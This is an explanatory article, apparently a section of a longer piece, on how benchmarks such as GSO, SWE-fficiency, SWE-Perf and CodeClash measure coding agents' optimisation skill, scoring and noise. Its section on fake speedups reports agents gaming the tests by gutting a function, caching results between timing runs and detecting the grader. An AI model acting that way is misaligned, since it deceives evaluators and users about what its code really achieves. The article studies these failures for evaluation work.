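None of these models is recent, so the strongest agents of late 2026 would probably do better. On GSO, the best model solved under 5% of the tasks in May 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to reach 25%, according to a GSO update, and Opus 4.6 had reached 41.2% by April 2026. For SWE-fficiency, LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page lists a higher score of 0.348, which MiniMax reported for its own M3 model in June 2026.

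On individual tasks, agents often beat the developer. One SWE-fficiency task is to speed up a function that turns a column of data into a dictionary in pandas, a data-analysis library. The developer made it 1.38 times as fast and GPT-5 mini made it 1.98 times as fast, a ratio of 1.43. In a GSO task, the developer added a simple check to code that reads image files. OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote the code to read only the essential information about each image instead of decompressing every frame. Shetty and colleagues call this approach fundamentally superior. Even on SWE-Perf, the agent was 0.4 points ahead of the developers on the scikit-learn tasks.

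GPT-5.2's patch was correct and ran faster than the developer's on 52% of the SWE-fficiency tasks, according to Ma and colleagues. Some of these wins may really be ties, because an exact copy of the developer's patch would measure as slightly faster about half the time. A large margin, as in the pandas example, is much better evidence that the model's patch is faster.

A large margin over the human patch also gives some protection against contamination. Shetty and colleagues argue that a model cannot beat the patch by a wide margin just by remembering it. Their argument holds for the patch itself, but the model might remember a later version of the library in which someone made the same function even faster.

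### How averaging hides the wins

GPT-5.2 beat the developer on more than half of the SWE-fficiency tasks, yet its overall score was only 0.148. The reason is again the harmonic mean. If $r_i$ is the agent's speedup on task *i* divided by the developer's, the score over *N* tasks is

$$\frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} 1/\max(r_i,\,0.001)}.$$

A task adds 1 to the sum in the denominator if the agent matches the developer, and 1,000 if the agent gets the minimum ratio of 0.001. An agent that matched the developer on 497 tasks and got the minimum on the last one would score 498/1,497, or 0.33. If it were infinitely fast on the last task instead, it would score 498/497, or about 1.002. The scale has no fixed top, but an agent can score far above 1 only by beating the developers on most of the tasks.

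Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, found that the ten worst tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum for each of eight agents. They rescored the same patches with a minimum ratio of 0.5:

| Model | Official score | Score with a minimum of 0.5 | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 0.904 | 0.986 |
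| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 0.867 | 0.950 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 | 0.952 | 1.006 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 0.944 | 1.004 |

On a typical task, the two strongest of these models produced code about as fast as the developer's, though their official scores make them look far behind. Chen and colleagues do not recommend 0.5 as the right minimum, and it gives generous credit to an agent that misses a huge speedup. Reporting the median beside the official score would give readers a fairer picture.

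The official rule is also oddly lenient towards broken patches. If a patch fails the correctness tests, the grader scores it as if the agent had changed nothing. So if the developer's patch made the program only 1.25 times faster, an agent's patch that breaks the program still gets a ratio of 1/1.25, or 0.8.

### Turning speed back into pass or fail

GSO avoids these problems by scoring each task as pass or fail and weighting all tasks equally. A patch passes if it is correct and at least 95% as fast as the developer's, so the twelvefold speedup in the earlier example earns no more than the fourfold one. Shetty and colleagues describe speed as unbounded and report raw speedups as a secondary measure, but the main score cannot exceed 100%.

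Agents may soon come close to saturating pass/fail scores on speed benchmarks. Chen and colleagues took the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks with reliable timings and picked the fastest correct patch from ten agents for each. That patch matched or beat the developer's on 384 tasks (85%). No single agent did this well, and picking the fastest of ten patches favors lucky timings. But if one agent could match the ten agents' combined result, a pass/fail score would be close to saturation.

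Setting the pass threshold above the developer's speed would help. GSO's leaderboard shows how scores change with the threshold, where 1 means matching the developer's speed. At 1.2, the developer's patch would fail every task, and an agent would pass a task only if its patch was at least 20% faster than the developer's. The maximum score would still be 100%, but any score above zero would require the agent to beat the developer on at least one task.

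### Timing noise

A unit test usually gives the same result every time, but running times vary with the machine and with whatever else it is doing. Chen and colleagues ran the developers' patches from all three benchmarks 12 times each, three times on each of four types of cloud computer:

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Developer's patch faster than the original code in all 12 runs | 91 | 48 | 470 |
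| Patch met the benchmark's own entry rule in all 12 runs | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.2% | −0.03% | −56.0% |
| Typical variation between runs | 3.8 points | 1.4 points | 2.4 points |

SWE-Perf has the least variation but the worst results, because most of its human patches barely change the running time when someone else measures it. An agent that did nothing could tie with the developer on such a task, so SWE-Perf's scores are weak evidence about agents or developers.

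The other two benchmarks look sounder. GSO's entry rule is strict, generally requiring every selected test to run at least 1.2 times as fast, and only 39 tasks met it every time. The plain comparison with the original code failed on only 11 tasks, including four that would not run properly.

Ma and colleagues report that SWE-fficiency's scores vary by less than 0.5% between runs on one type of machine. That makes a leaderboard repeatable, but it does not show that the same patches would win on different hardware.

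### Speedups that are not real

Agents can also make a program faster by making it do less. In SWE-fficiency, some agents edited a pandas function that applies a calculation to groups of data, making it return the data unchanged. The slow script ran faster, but other code that used the function would break. Other agents stored results from one timing run to reuse in the next, or checked whether the grader was running the code. Ma and colleagues added defences against both tricks.

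The correctness tests matter more here than on SWE-bench, because an agent can nearly always gain speed by dropping a case that no test covers. GenProg's patches similarly passed by deleting features that the tests didn't check. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), which tested seven combinations of model and harness on twelve tasks, concludes that raw speedup is unreliable because large gains can come from measurement errors, shortcuts or overfitting to the visible tests.

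GSO gives the agent one speed test and grades its patch with others. The prompt, reproduced on Epoch AI's *GSO* page, also tells the agent not to optimise only for the inputs shown. That has not been enough, so GSO's leaderboard now includes a second score that penalises detected cheating. The detector compares each patch with the developer's solution and the tests, which should catch stored answers but could also count against a legitimate solution that looks nothing like the developer's.

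SPEC has had similar trouble. Compilers translate source code into instructions for a processor, and another participant on Hacker News recalled that compiler makers had added optimisations so specific that they helped one SPEC program and almost nothing else. A benchmark without a maximum score can still reward work that is of little use outside it.

### Limits on speed

A speed score has no fixed maximum, but every program has a limit. Suppose 9 of the program's 12 seconds go on calculations and the other 3 on waiting for a disk that the agent cannot change. Even if the calculations took no time at all, the program would need 3 seconds, so the largest possible speedup is fourfold. In general, if an agent can improve only a share *f* of the running time, the speedup cannot exceed

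$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

Agent A would have reached that limit exactly, and agent B's 1 second would be impossible. The developer's 4 seconds would leave little room for improvement. Some calculations also have a mathematical minimum number of steps.

For most real programs, nobody knows how fast they could run. This gives speed benchmarks an advantage over SWE-bench, because agents can keep looking for improvements that the benchmark's builders never thought of. But when scores stop rising, evaluators cannot easily tell whether further speedups exist that the agents failed to find. As agents approach the limit on a task, the run times they achieve will converge, and their ranking will depend on measurement noise.

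### Programs that compete

Competitive benchmarks need no reference solution. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025), agents write programs that play against each other in six games, including poker, a tank battle called RoboCode, and BattleSnake, in which snakes try to survive on a grid.

A tournament between two agents has 15 rounds. In each round, each agent gets up to 30 turns to edit its code, and then the two programs play. The agents receive the records of the games but cannot see each other's code. They remember nothing from earlier rounds except what they wrote in their own files. The agent that wins more rounds wins the tournament.

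Yang and colleagues ran eight models through 1,680 tournaments and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If agents A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the estimated chance that A wins a tournament is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

| Model | Rating | Estimated chance of beating GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | – |
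| o3 | 1343 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 21% |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | 11% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 9% |

The tournaments exposed weaknesses that a single bug fix would not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to change a failing strategy. Part of the drop must come from opponent strength, since an agent that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent. But the models' limited testing also supports the authors' view. Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in only 56% of rounds, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about a fifth.

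### Agents against human-written players

Sonnet 4.5 did not win any rounds against a program written by a human expert. For a broader comparison, Yang and colleagues arranged human-written programs in two ladders, one of 58 programs for the game RobotRumble and one of 264 for Core War, in which programs compete for control of a computer's memory. An agent plays seven rounds against each program and moves on only if it wins most of them, including the last. No model completed either ladder.

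This does not show how the models would do against the best human programs, because one failure ends a climb. An agent with a 98% chance of getting past each of the 264 Core War programs would finish the ladder about once in 200 attempts. Most climbs ended when the agent lost the last round against an opponent, not when it lost most of the rounds. The models are also from 2025, so the results are poor evidence about current agents.

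Rating agents and human-written programs in one pool would be more informative, because an agent could then be rated above every human program. Yang and colleagues have already done most of the work this requires, since they rank the human programs by Elo to build the ladders.

### Ratings depend on the opponents

An Elo rating measures an agent only relative to the others in the pool. The formula uses differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating wouldn't change its predictions. CodeClash uses a base of 1200, and its eight ratings average almost exactly that. If all eight agents improved equally, their ratings would stay the same. To measure progress over time, evaluators have to keep some opponents fixed, such as old agents or human-written programs.

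Which model ranks first also depends on which games the benchmark includes. Sonnet 4.5 has a rating of 1641 in Core War, a programming game from the 1980s, compared with 1199 for GPT-5. In poker, GPT-5 is first and Sonnet 4.5 is fourth. A simple average of the six game ratings puts Sonnet 4.5 ahead by 1425 to 1394, but without Core War, GPT-5 leads by 1432 to 1382.

A perfect tournament record, like a perfect score on a set of tasks, would not show the upper limit of an agent's ability. But each new agent that developers release can become an opponent, and a stronger opponent makes the test harder without anyone writing a new task. This stops working only if a game has a perfect strategy and the best agents all find it.

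### Work that has a number to optimise

Little of what developers do comes with such a number. From 102,241 pull requests, He and colleagues kept 140 tasks, about one in 730. Most changes to software are not meant to make it faster, though many pull requests were dropped for other reasons, such as code that would not install. In the invented blogging program, nobody would care whether the function that removes duplicate tags took one microsecond or two.

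Speed is only part of what matters, even in optimisation work. Ma and colleagues found that agents often stored results or added special cases for particular inputs, while developers restructured the slow code. The agents' changes tended to be harder to maintain, so a maintainer might reject a patch that is faster than the human one. Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that their score also leaves out memory use, which often rises when a program stores results to save time.

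The benchmarks also leave out part of an engineer's job. Chen and colleagues point out that engineers usually have to find which part of a large system is slow and decide whether it is worth fixing, whereas the agent starts with a slow script or a list of functions. CodeClash leaves more of these decisions to the agent, but its programs are smaller and more self-contained than most real software, and few software projects involve competing against an opponent.
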